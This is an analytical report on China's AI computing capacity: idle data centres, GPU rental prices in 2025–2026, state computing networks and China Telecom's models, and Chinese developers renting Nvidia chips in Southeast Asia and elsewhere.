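Reuters reported in July 2025 that data centre utilisation was as low as 20% to 30%, according to Developing Telecoms. The wording "as low as" suggests that this range describes the worst centres rather than the average. Reuters also counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the previous year.

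ChinaTalk's article gives an even lower figure, 5%, as the usual upper limit for privately run computing resources, but this figure calls for more caution. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a similar figure from a research body under China's planning agency, but that one is for CPUs, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. The ChinaTalk article also mentions that Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, which sell public cloud services, had urged the government to move more computing to public clouds.

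Beijing responded by making it harder to build data centres. The planning agency stopped granting energy quotas for new ones, with possible exceptions for those that used Huawei chips in one of eight designated regions. The city of Dezhou required the contractor for one centre to run it for at least five years and earn a minimum revenue from it. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the central government had also begun planning a national service to sell surplus computing power.

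### Why couldn't developers train on the idle chips?

The 260,000 idle cards were more than 100 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Unlike DeepSeek's chips, though, most of them were not in one cluster with a fast network.

An Lin, who heads a research centre at Alibaba Cloud, said that many so-called 10,000-GPU clusters did not operate as single clusters. Some owners added up chips in several data centres, each with a few hundred or a few thousand. Others had 10,000 chips in one building but used them as separate groups for different models. Only a few had the network, scheduling software and protection against failures needed to train one model on all the chips at once. An's employer sells such clusters, but the distinction does matter for pre-training.

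According to Caijing, the two state-backed groups, telecom companies and local governments, had the worst problems with idle chips, partly because they had bought Chinese ones. China Mobile alone invited bids for more than 9,200 Huawei Ascend servers. Most developers had written their software for Nvidia chips, and many were not ready to move it to Chinese chips.

SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) shows that the mismatch has lasted. In July 2026, telecom operators in eastern China were asking 13,500 to 15,000 yuan a month for a server with eight Ascend 910B2s. For the same rated 16-bit computing power, this was less than half the price of an H100 server, but the servers were hard to rent out. Interested companies wanted to add the chips to Ascend clusters in their own data centres, while the operators' servers were in other buildings and couldn't easily be moved. Meanwhile, Huawei's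 newer 910C was in short supply.

Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global. He said that training needs large clusters while inference needs small ones, and that capacity is tight at busy hours and idle at others. He added that places with cheap electricity often have few customers. Lower rents can attract customers to idle servers, but they can't combine scattered servers into the large clusters that training needs.

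### Which rents rose in 2026?

TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) reported in April that H100 rents had been climbing since October 2025. It gives monthly rents of 50,000–60,000 yuan before the rise and 80,000–90,000 yuan after it. That would be an increase of about 55% between the midpoints, more than the 20%–30% in the title, but the later price includes rack space and the earlier one may not.

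Part of the rise was worldwide. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the rent on a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40%, from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chinese rents were lower in October, probably because of the surplus, but had nearly caught up by April.

By November the rent in and around Beijing was 96,000 yuan, according to 中财网, which counts this as a rise of almost half from 65,000 in June. That starting point looks too low. SMM recorded a telecom operator offering 65,000 to 68,000 yuan in early July, but owners were reluctant to accept. They were asking 75,000 to 80,000 that month, and from those prices the rise was about a quarter.

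SMM's new price index gives a similar figure for November. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) reports 16.535 yuan per card-hour on November 20, or about 95,000 yuan a month for eight cards. The index converts prices for several kinds of chip, including the A100, H20 and Ascend 910B, into H100 terms, so it isn't strictly an H100 price, but it is still the best evidence that the whole market has recovered. Even so, H100 rents are only a little over half of their early 2024 peak.

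Newer chips cost more to rent. An eight-chip H200 server reached 140,000 yuan a month in August, according to SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026), while a data centre in Zhejiang was offering an H100 server for 76,000. Customers were paying nearly twice as much largely for the H200's extra memory, which suggests that much of the demand came from running large models, although extra memory also helps with training. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300s cost up to 190,000 yuan on short contracts (CryptoRank's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch*), about the same price per unit of 8-bit arithmetic as the H100 server.

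Rental prices for cheaper consumer cards have recovered much less. A server with eight of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards rented for about 7,000 yuan in July 2026, at the bottom of the 7,000 to 8,000 yuan range that KrASIA gave for late 2024.

Prices probably rose mainly because demand for inference grew. Chinese AI models processed 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to official figures cited by TrendForce. Memory and other parts also became more expensive. Alibaba Cloud raised prices for computing cards, including one of its own T-Head chips, by 5% to 34% in April, and Tencent Cloud raised its prices by 5% in May.

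Supply could not grow to match demand. Even used servers gained value. One H200 system was bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, and more than a year later it was worth 3 million yuan. At August's rent, its owner would earn back the purchase price in about a year and a half, before electricity and other costs. By November, Chinese companies were also finding it harder to rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy the types still permitted, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

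Rents for the newest chips may have peaked worldwide. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). Elon Musk replied that only clusters of up to about 5,000 chips with slower networks were getting cheaper, while rents for large, fast clusters were still rising sharply. His company SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he had an interest in the claim. Even if world prices fall, Chinese rents may not, because export controls limit how many of these chips can reach China.

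### How large a cluster can a developer rent?

In July 2026, two customers were each looking for 128 H100 servers. SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026) quotes a provider saying that no single supplier could deliver that many in one cluster. Suppliers doubted the orders were genuine, and industry insiders pointed out that 128 servers were far more than a customer would need to run DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The insiders seem to have assumed the buyers wanted to run a model rather than train one.

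A cluster of 128 servers holds 1,024 chips, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. At 40% utilisation, it would take about nine months to pre-train V4-Pro. The largest blocks that SMM listed that week had 64 servers.

This evidence covers only the open market, and SMM would not necessarily see a private contract between a developer and a large cloud company, such as Moonshot's reported agreement with Alibaba. A Chinese developer that wants to rent enough chips for a frontier run has to use one of a few large clouds or look abroad. The many smaller providers can still help with post-training, which developers can do on much smaller clusters, as the Shenzhen team did with V4-Pro.

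## What have state computing networks contributed to frontier training?

There is no public evidence that any leading Chinese model depends on state-run computing. State-owned China Telecom has trained large models on its own clusters, once using about twice as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, but its models have not been among China's best. The state has probably influenced frontier training more by deciding where data centres go and which chips they should contain than by supplying compute.

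### Four things with similar names

News reports about China's state computing network often mix up four things.

| | Who pays? | Who uses it? | How does a developer get time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "East Data, West Computing" hubs | Mostly companies, with some public money | Companies that build or rent data centres there | From whoever owns the data centre |
| National integrated computing network | Providers buy the chips, public bodies run the platform | Registered companies | Through an online marketplace |
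| Intelligent computing centres | Mostly local governments and state-owned companies | Mainly local companies and public agencies | By contract with the operator, sometimes with a voucher |
| Telecom companies' clusters | The telecom companies | Their own laboratories and cloud customers | As an ordinary cloud customer |

The hub plan began with guidelines that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, issued with the industry ministry and two other bodies at the end of 2020, according to China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing*. In early 2022 the government approved eight regional hubs and ten data centre clusters (China Daily's *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022)). A "cluster" in this plan is a group of data centres in one area, whose chips may not be connected by a fast network.

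The government chooses a hub's region and sets conditions, and companies do most of the building. The hub itself has no computing time to allocate. The NDRC wants data centres in the Inner Mongolia hub to draw less than 1.2 times as much electricity as their computers use, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* puts public investment in the whole plan at $6.1 billion out of about $28 billion by August 2024. By mid-2026, private computing companies had invested more than 200 billion yuan ($29 billion) in Inner Mongolia alone (China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026)). Huawei's Horinger campus and DeepSeek's planned site at Ulanqab are both there.

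Cheap power, one of the region's attractions, makes little difference to the cost of training on Nvidia chips. At Inner Mongolia's price of about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run and cool an H100 costs about half a yuan an hour, while renting the chip cost about 16.5 yuan an hour in November.

The national network is meant to join the hubs. Five authorities, including the NDRC and the national data bureau, published a plan for it in December 2023 and aimed to have a preliminary system by the end of 2025 (Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023)). The network would pool ordinary, AI and supercomputing capacity, according to South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*. It evidently isn't finished, because the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 still lists establishing it as a goal (People's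 Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026)).

Parts of the state network do work. More than 70 transmission channels connect the hubs and other important regions, and an online platform lists over 2,000 computing products, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). China Daily counts more than 200 providers and 10,000 business users on the platform. For a developer, the platform is more like a marketplace where many owners advertise what they have, though Xinhua likens the underlying hub plan to a power grid. The published figures don't show how many chips a customer can book on one fast network, the number that matters for pre-training.

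The government can also see more of the country's computing capacity than before. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing power (China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026)). In June, a test system at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen already covered the ten clusters and some places outside the hubs (China Daily, 2026). Monitoring can reveal idle chips, but it doesn't connect them or give the state control over who uses them.

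Many of the intelligent computing centres have stood idle, and some of the others do work that has little to do with frontier training. One in Lichuan, a city in Hubei province, handles tourism, government services and data from a nearby satellite receiving station, according to Xinhua.

Some cities also issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting chips. Shenzhen announced in December 2024 that it would issue up to 500 million yuan ($70 million) of vouchers a year for developing and training models. Zhipu alone may have spent as much as 1.8 billion yuan on computing in 2025. Vouchers can therefore help a small company with post-training, but a whole city's annual supply would not cover one frontier developer's computing bill. Vouchers also don't add any chips, so the company still has to find a provider with a suitable cluster.

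The telecom companies have the state-owned clusters most relevant to frontier training. They buy chips with their own budgets, use some themselves and rent out others through their clouds. China Mobile, for example, is building AI data centres and gigawatt-scale parks.

### China Telecom's models

China Telecom trained its first TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100s. It trained the next series on up to 8,000 Huawei Ascends at its cloud division's computing centre in Shanghai, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

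| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B | 115 billion | 115 billion | 10 trillion | Up to 8,000 |
| TeleChat3-105B | 105 billion | 4.7 billion | 15 trillion | Number not given |
| Largest TeleChat3 | 1.1 trillion | Not given | Not given | 8,192 |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion | 17 billion | Not given | 8,192 |

TeleChat2-115B is the best evidence that state-owned clusters can handle a large run. The rule of thumb gives

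6 × (115 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about twice the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V3. Wang and colleagues report utilisation of 34% on 6,144 chips. If these were Ascend 910Bs, the run would have taken about 100 days at that rate.

In its first announcement, China Telecom said it had trained this model and an unnamed one with a trillion parameters on tens of thousands of Chinese chips, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. Wang and colleagues mention no more than 8,000 chips for the TeleChat2 series. The larger number may combine several clusters, and it isn't good evidence of the size of a single run.

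The later models seem to have needed less compute. TeleChat3-105B took about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighth of V3's total, based on the token count reported in RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*. If China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, it would have needed about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of V4-Pro's compute. The trillion-parameter TeleChat3 could have used much more, but *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't give the amount of training text.

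### How good are they?

In China Telecom's own tests, T1-115B, a reasoning model in the TeleChat2 series, beat OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o. Both OpenAI models were roughly a year old when the results came out in July 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 six months earlier. TeleChat3 still trailed the leading American models on important tests, according to KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips*. Liu and colleagues give no capability scores for it.

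Xing4.1-Preview, released in late 2026, has done better. On SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of tests, it tied for third in agent tasks with 96.2 points and came third in programming with 73.3 (量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026)). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash tied for first in agent tasks with 96.6 (智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026)).

The agent test can't separate the best models because their scores are so close to 100. The programming result is more impressive, since Xing scored ten points higher than a version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash. The original V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, about as many as Xing, so this is a fair comparison between mid-sized models. The result doesn't show that Xing matches the largest Chinese models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

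China Telecom may have contributed more through its engineering than through its models. Huawei engineers helped write the TeleChat3 report, which describes a fault that other Ascend users could easily have run into. The chips have a power-saving mode that slows them down when their workload appears light. Training a mixture-of-experts model involves many very short calculations, which triggered this mode. Changing the firmware raised training speed by 25–30% on 4,096 devices.

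The Xing team said in a livestream co-hosted by 量子位 that tuning had raised its training efficiency on the Ascend 910C from 60% to 93% of what Nvidia hardware of equal computing power would achieve. It also said its large Chinese-made clusters were available more than 96% of the time. These are the developer's own figures, and an individual Ascend is still less powerful than a recent Nvidia chip, but the gain from tuning suggests that much of the early loss came from software.

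The team is now training a trillion-parameter model and has run into problems it didn't see with its 285-billion-parameter model. At one point the larger model predicted text better than the smaller one but did worse on tests. The team traced this to tiny differences between the calculations used in training and those used to run the finished model. Other developers moving to Ascend chips could save time by learning from these problems.

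Like Alibaba, China Telecom has its model laboratory and its cloud in the same group. The group is state-owned, but that doesn't mean a public network provided computing power to an outside developer.

### Pengcheng Laboratory and private developers

Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, comes closer to that. In 2021, nearly three years before iFlytek's Spark 3.5, it worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter model trained on 2,048 Ascend 910s at the laboratory. Later that year, Baidu and the laboratory released ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a 260-billion-parameter model trained partly on the laboratory's machines.

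Titan is the best example of a prominent private developer using state computing for a major model. It was one of China's largest language models at the time, but its training run was small by present standards. Even if it had trained on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI's GPT-3 did, it would have needed only about a seventh of V3's pre-training compute. Baidu also had its own clusters, so Titan doesn't show that the company depended on the laboratory.

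Most of today's leading developers own their chips or rent from Alibaba. Zhipu is the most likely exception, because one of its outside suppliers could be a state telecom company. If so, Zhipu is probably an ordinary paying customer.

### Can 40 cities work as one data centre?

The Future Network Test Facility is an experimental network that began operating on December 3, 2025. It connects 40 cities with 55,000 kilometres of fibre and, unlike the ordinary internet, guarantees how quickly data will arrive. Introl, a data centre contractor, cites Chinese media reports that computers spread across about 2,000 kilometres could work together on the network at 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. If this were true of pre-training, China could combine its scattered chips into frontier clusters.

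Distance makes it difficult to train one model across several sites. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometres of fibre, and the delay adds up when chips exchange results constantly. In the 285-billion-parameter Xing model, 43 of the 45 layers contain experts. If those experts were 2,000 kilometres from the rest of the model, data would have to travel to them and back twice per layer, once to make predictions and once to work out adjustments to the model. Those 172 one-way trips would add about 1.7 seconds of waiting for every small batch of text, even with unlimited bandwidth.

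A more practical method is to keep a full copy of the model at each site and train each copy on different text, so the sites need to combine their adjustments only once per step. *TeleChat to Xing4* explains that China Telecom did something similar with Xing on a single cluster. The team kept frequent exchanges within groups of chips with very fast links, and sent only combined adjustments over the slower links between groups.

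Even this involves a lot of data, since one set of adjustments for a model of Xing's size takes up 570 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Liu Yunjie, who directs the test facility, gave results from two demonstrations. In one, his team sent 72 terabytes of radio telescope data in just under 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits per second. Liu said this would take 699 days over the ordinary internet, but that figure implies a connection of only about 10 megabits per second, slower than many homes have. The demonstration's speed was half that of the connection Wang and colleagues describe for a single server in the TeleChat2 cluster. At the demonstration's speed, one set of Xing's adjustments would take about 46 seconds to send.

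The other result concerned a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Each training step took about 16 seconds on the facility and would have taken over 20 seconds longer without its guaranteed connections. Over the 500,000 steps that Liu considers typical, the connections would cut training time from more than 200 days to about 93.

That is a large improvement over an ordinary long-distance network, but it doesn't support the figure of 98%. To support that figure, Liu's team would have to time the same model on the same number of chips in one building. The published account doesn't report such a test, and it doesn't give the number of chips or the distance between the participating sites. The network reaches forty cities, but a test between two neighbouring cities would be far easier than one across the whole country.

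A 16-second step is physically possible, because fibre can carry many 100-gigabit channels and sites can exchange adjustments less often. The facility may well be useful for moving training data or some kinds of distributed training. But no developer is known to have used it for a frontier model, and in China Telecom's published designs the most frequent communication is still between chips that are close together.

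### Beijing's instructions on chips

The state also influences training by steering companies' chip purchases. After Washington agreed to H200 sales, Chinese authorities asked major technology companies to consider Chinese chips first, according to Asia Times. The request was weaker than a ban, and some H200s still arrived.

The rules for state-funded data centres seem stricter. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators had told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on projects further along case by case.

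These instructions guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which should help them improve their products. The instructions also make new state-funded centres less useful to developers that still prefer Nvidia chips for pre-training. Asia Times reports that many Chinese companies are looking for Nvidia chips in Singapore and neighbouring Johor, Malaysia.

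## How much do Chinese developers train on chips rented abroad?

Chinese companies probably rent the equivalent of around a million H100s outside China, more than half as much computing power as they own. Only some of these rented chips belong to Western cloud companies. People with direct knowledge say Alibaba and ByteDance have trained recent models on chips rented abroad, which is the best evidence that Chinese frontier training depends on rented capacity. But nobody has publicly traced a released model to a particular foreign cluster.

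### Training in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The article, republished by The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, relies on two people with direct knowledge. They said training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. The companies typically leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran, which American export rules allowed at the time.

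The link with the H20 is slightly surprising, because that chip suits inference better than training. One possible explanation is that, without new H20s, the companies had to use more of their H800s in China to serve users, which left fewer for training.

DeepSeek was an exception. The newspaper's sources said it trained its models in China, on Nvidia chips it had collected before the export bans took effect. This matches DeepSeek's own papers, which makes the rest of their account more believable.

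The article doesn't identify any model versions or data centres, or give the number of chips or the share of training that had moved abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to questions. Tan goes further and writes that the two companies seem to have relied "primarily" on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. That is probably too strong, and it is more likely that both companies train at home and abroad. A few months before the article, Omdia found that both were using their H800s and H20s mainly to develop their own models, and Alibaba has since said that it trains Qwen partly on T-Head chips.

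Training is easier to move abroad than most computing work because it doesn't need to be near users, as Fortune (2025) explained in an article on Malaysia's data centres. Developers can also send people with the work, and Futurism's *Manchurian Moves* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers were flying to other countries to get around the American restrictions.

Some training has to stay in China, though. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies aren't allowed to take private data out of the country, so they can't customise a model abroad with a Chinese client's records. This restriction affects post-training for particular customers much more than pre-training, which uses mostly public text.

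### Deals that have become public

Journalists have reported several rental deals, nearly always citing unnamed sources. The Financial Times first reported two Tencent deals, which Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips* and ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) describe. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* covers a plan by ByteDance and Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. TweakTown's *Loophole* summarises an older report in The Information that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States.

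The dates in the table are when the deals were reported, except for Megaspeed, where the date is that of Nvidia's audit.

| Date | Lessee | Owner of the chips | Country | Chips | Value | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ByteDance | Oracle | United States | Not given | Not given | AI | TweakTown |
| Late 2025 | Unnamed Chinese customers | Megaspeed | Not given | Not given; about 50,000 in dispute | Not given | Not given | Grunewald |
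| November 2025 | INF Tech | Not named | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | Not given | Training for finance and science | Tan |
| December 2025 | Tencent | Datasection | Japan | Much of a stock of 15,000 B200s | Over $1.2 billion | Not given | Wccftech |
| March 2026 | ByteDance | Aolani | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | Over $2.5 billion (hardware) | AI research, overseas customers | The Standard, AI钦天监 |
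| 2026 | ByteDance | Oracle | Southeast Asia | Equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, forecast | Not given | Not given | SemiAnalysis |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | Not named | Southeast Asia | Blackwells, number not given | Not given | Not given | AI钦天监 |
| October 2026 | Tencent | Oracle | Southeast Asia | About 100,000, since cancelled | About $7 billion | Training models and agents | ChinaTechNews |

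All these reports predate November 19, 2026, when a US rule began requiring licences for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes the first effects.

**INF Tech.** The smallest deal with a known number of chips, 2,300 Blackwells rented by the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, is large enough to train a leading Chinese model. A B200, like a B300, is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so the cluster matches nearly 6,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could pre-train DeepSeek's V3 in about 17 days and V4-Pro in about seven weeks. Tan writes that the chips could fine-tune frontier models but were orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. Tan may have been thinking of the largest American models, which need far more.

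Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Seeking access is much weaker evidence of frontier training than renting a cluster of this size.

ByteDance plans to use a cluster from Aolani with about 500 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each. The cluster would be equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, a little more than Huawei's Horinger campus held in August, and could in theory complete a pre-training run the size of V4-Pro's in about three days. Aolani would own and operate the machines, and Nvidia raised no objection as long as the cluster complied with American export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

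Aolani had already been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). But Aolani told the Wall Street Journal that it had only about $100 million of hardware in operation, which is probably no more than a few thousand H100s. The plan would have required it to own at least 25 times that much hardware, so the report isn't evidence that ByteDance ever got the 36,000 chips. The Decoder reports that ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia.

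**Tencent and Datasection.** Datasection sold marketing services before moving into AI infrastructure, and its chips are in a data centre outside Osaka, according to MEXC. Tan says Tencent is gaining access to all 15,000 chips, but the Financial Times wrote that Tencent had contracts for "a significant portion" of them. Benzinga reports that Tencent has most of the first batch. Even half of the 15,000 would be equivalent to about 19,000 H100s, enough for a large training run. Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party, so Datasection's direct customer was apparently another company.

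Tencent's $7 billion lease from Oracle would have been its largest abroad, covering five years of capacity in several data centres, with about 30% of the price paid in advance. Oracle cancelled it after American officials raised concerns, the Financial Times reported on November 4, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (Business Standard, *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026). Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited the company and urged it to support Chinese chips, according to *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

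Neither company had said which chips were involved, as Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, pointed out. The price offers a clue:

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour

Downing calculated that this was 43% below standard H100 rents. The Aolani plan implies that a B200 costs about $69,000, including its share of the server. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost Oracle $6.9 billion, almost the whole value of the lease, before it paid for electricity or buildings. Many of the chips were therefore probably older or cheaper, unless the reported value was too low. The lease covered about 100,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s or H200s, and 250,000 if they were all B200s.

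### Who owns the chips?

Chinese companies can use chips abroad that belong to an American cloud company, a company from a third country, or themselves. Only the American cloud company's chips are Western cloud capacity in the usual sense.

Oracle is the best-documented American supplier. The Information's report on Oracle's rentals to ByteDance relied on two anonymous sources, who also said that China Telecom had made similar arrangements with other cloud providers. The Information has also named Google and Microsoft among the companies renting advanced chips to Chinese customers, according to *China has always had access to cutting-edge hardware*. These reports show that American clouds rented chips to Chinese customers, but they don't give the scale of the rentals.

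SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer and expected their largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That is about 625,000 H100-equivalents, nearly five times as much as the INF Tech, Datasection and Aolani deals combined. Unless the forecast was far too high, most of the rented capacity in the public record belonged to Oracle, an American company. Otherwise, the evidence points mainly to suppliers from third countries.

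Aolani, Datasection and Megaspeed are third-country suppliers. American officials have less direct authority over such companies than over Oracle, but can restrict the supply of chips to them.

Chinese companies also have their own sites abroad. Alibaba Cloud opened a data centre in Malaysia in the late 2010s to serve local companies, according to The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025). It now has five there, including two that opened in June 2026. Tencent Cloud (2025) announced its third data centre in Jakarta. AI钦天监 reports that ByteDance has been the main tenant of a site in Johor, in southern Malaysia, since its first phase opened in October 2022. The site has a planned capacity of 110 megawatts. A developer is building another site for ByteDance in Brazil, due to start operating in 2027.

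A Chinese company that runs its own servers at such a site has an owned cluster abroad. The export controls limit which chips it can put there, because Nvidia may not sell Blackwells to Chinese customers. The H200 is an exception, and the American licences required most H200s to stay outside mainland China.

Chinese companies may well own tens of thousands of H200s abroad, which they could use for training without renting from anyone. Nvidia reported third-quarter sales of $2.4 billion to Chinese customers, which would be about 120,000 H200s at the $20,000 each that ByteDance had hoped to pay. Grunewald thinks about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. The difference of 80,000 is rough, since the actual price may have been higher and some chips may still have been in transit.

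A data centre's location doesn't show which of these arrangements it is used for. ByteDance and Tencent operate in Johor alongside Microsoft and Oracle, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*. One campus there, run by the Singaporean company DayOne, holds about 584,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The campus has seven times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus, on less than three times the electrical power.

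The DayOne campus could be the ByteDance and Oracle cluster. Its size is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast of 625,000, and Epoch AI estimates that it reached full capacity by October 2026, not long after the summer. ByteDance is DayOne's largest client, and The Exchange Asia's *Oracle Advances Indonesia Cloud Strategy with DayOne Partnership* reports that Oracle planned to lease another DayOne site, on the Indonesian island of Batam. This evidence is circumstantial, and ByteDance may instead rent from DayOne directly. If the campus is the same cluster, a Singaporean company runs the building, an American company owns the chips and a Chinese company uses them.

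### How much do Chinese companies rent in total?

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that the total is at least 670,000 H100-equivalents and at most 9 million.

King's upper bound starts with Epoch AI's count of American-designed chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, which is roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

1. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
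2. Subtracting the capacity that American frontier laboratories use leaves about 11 million.
3. Sorting through the buyers that Epoch AI groups together as "Other" reduces this to about 9 million that customers could rent.

The result is an estimate of the whole market, which includes companies all over the world, so it is of little use for working out the Chinese share. Epoch AI also notes that the big cloud companies rent out only part of their computing power, so the 9 million may include chips that Google and Microsoft use for their own products.

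The cost also rules out anything close to 9 million. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 9 million would cost about $158 billion a year. Rhodium Group estimates that 13 listed Chinese companies together plan to spend less than that, $139 billion, on AI infrastructure this year. King also considers the figure of 9 million far too high, and thinks the true amount is probably around 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

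The lower bound is based on known rentals, so its accuracy depends on the reports of them. INF Tech's chips, all 15,000 of Datasection's and the full Aolani plan come to about 133,000 H100-equivalents. To reach 670,000, the total must include at least one much larger deal, and ByteDance's capacity at Oracle is the obvious candidate. Tencent's lease from Oracle can't be part of the total, because King was writing in May.

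The figure of 670,000 is not a true minimum either, because the known deals include chips that a supplier planned to install, and Oracle's cancellation shows that even a signed contract may not be fulfilled. But journalists have probably missed some deals. In November 2026 Nvidia told its cloud partners to sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese customers under new contracts, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Such a limit would have had little point unless some partners were selling more than half of their capacity to Chinese companies, or soon would be.

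King's lower figure is near the bottom of the 90% range around ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million. Corvino estimated that Chinese companies' models needed 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the companies own 1.8 million, which also leaves about 1 million to rent. This agreement is only limited support for the estimate, because any error in the demand figure becomes proportionally larger after the subtraction. If demand were 30% lower, the remainder would be under 200,000, and if it were 30% higher, about 1.8 million. Corvino says the demand figure involves a good deal of guesswork, so an error of 30% is quite possible.

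Renting a million H100-equivalents abroad is at least financially and physically possible. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $18 billion a year, which companies the size of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could afford. DayOne's campus alone holds more than half that much computing power, regardless of who uses it.

The total is harder to check against company accounts, because payments for rented chips can appear as capital spending and be mistaken for purchases of equipment. Tencent's capital spending rose by 176% to 53 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of advance payments for AI computing and data centres, according to ChinaTechNews. The 30% due in advance under the Oracle lease would have been about $2.1 billion, more than a quarter of that spending.

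King writes that renting could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power, but that percentage seems to leave out smuggled chips. Chinese companies own 1.8 million H100-equivalents when smuggled chips are included. Renting would add about 37% to that total using King's figure of 670,000 H100-equivalents, or about 56% using ChinaTalk's figure of one million.

The Megaspeed case shows how uncertain the boundary between rented and smuggled chips is. The allegations against the company cover roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents. These chips count as rented capacity if they are in data centres abroad, as Megaspeed maintains, and as smuggled if they went to China. An analyst who takes the two totals from separate reports could count the same chips twice.

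### How much of it is for training?

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much of the rented capacity is used for training and how much for serving users. ByteDance has a huge audience abroad through TikTok, and Alibaba sells cloud services there. Sources told the Financial Times that Chinese companies use Southeast Asian data centres both for overseas customers and for training. ByteDance's plan with Aolani included both uses. Companies can also switch chips between the two as their needs change.

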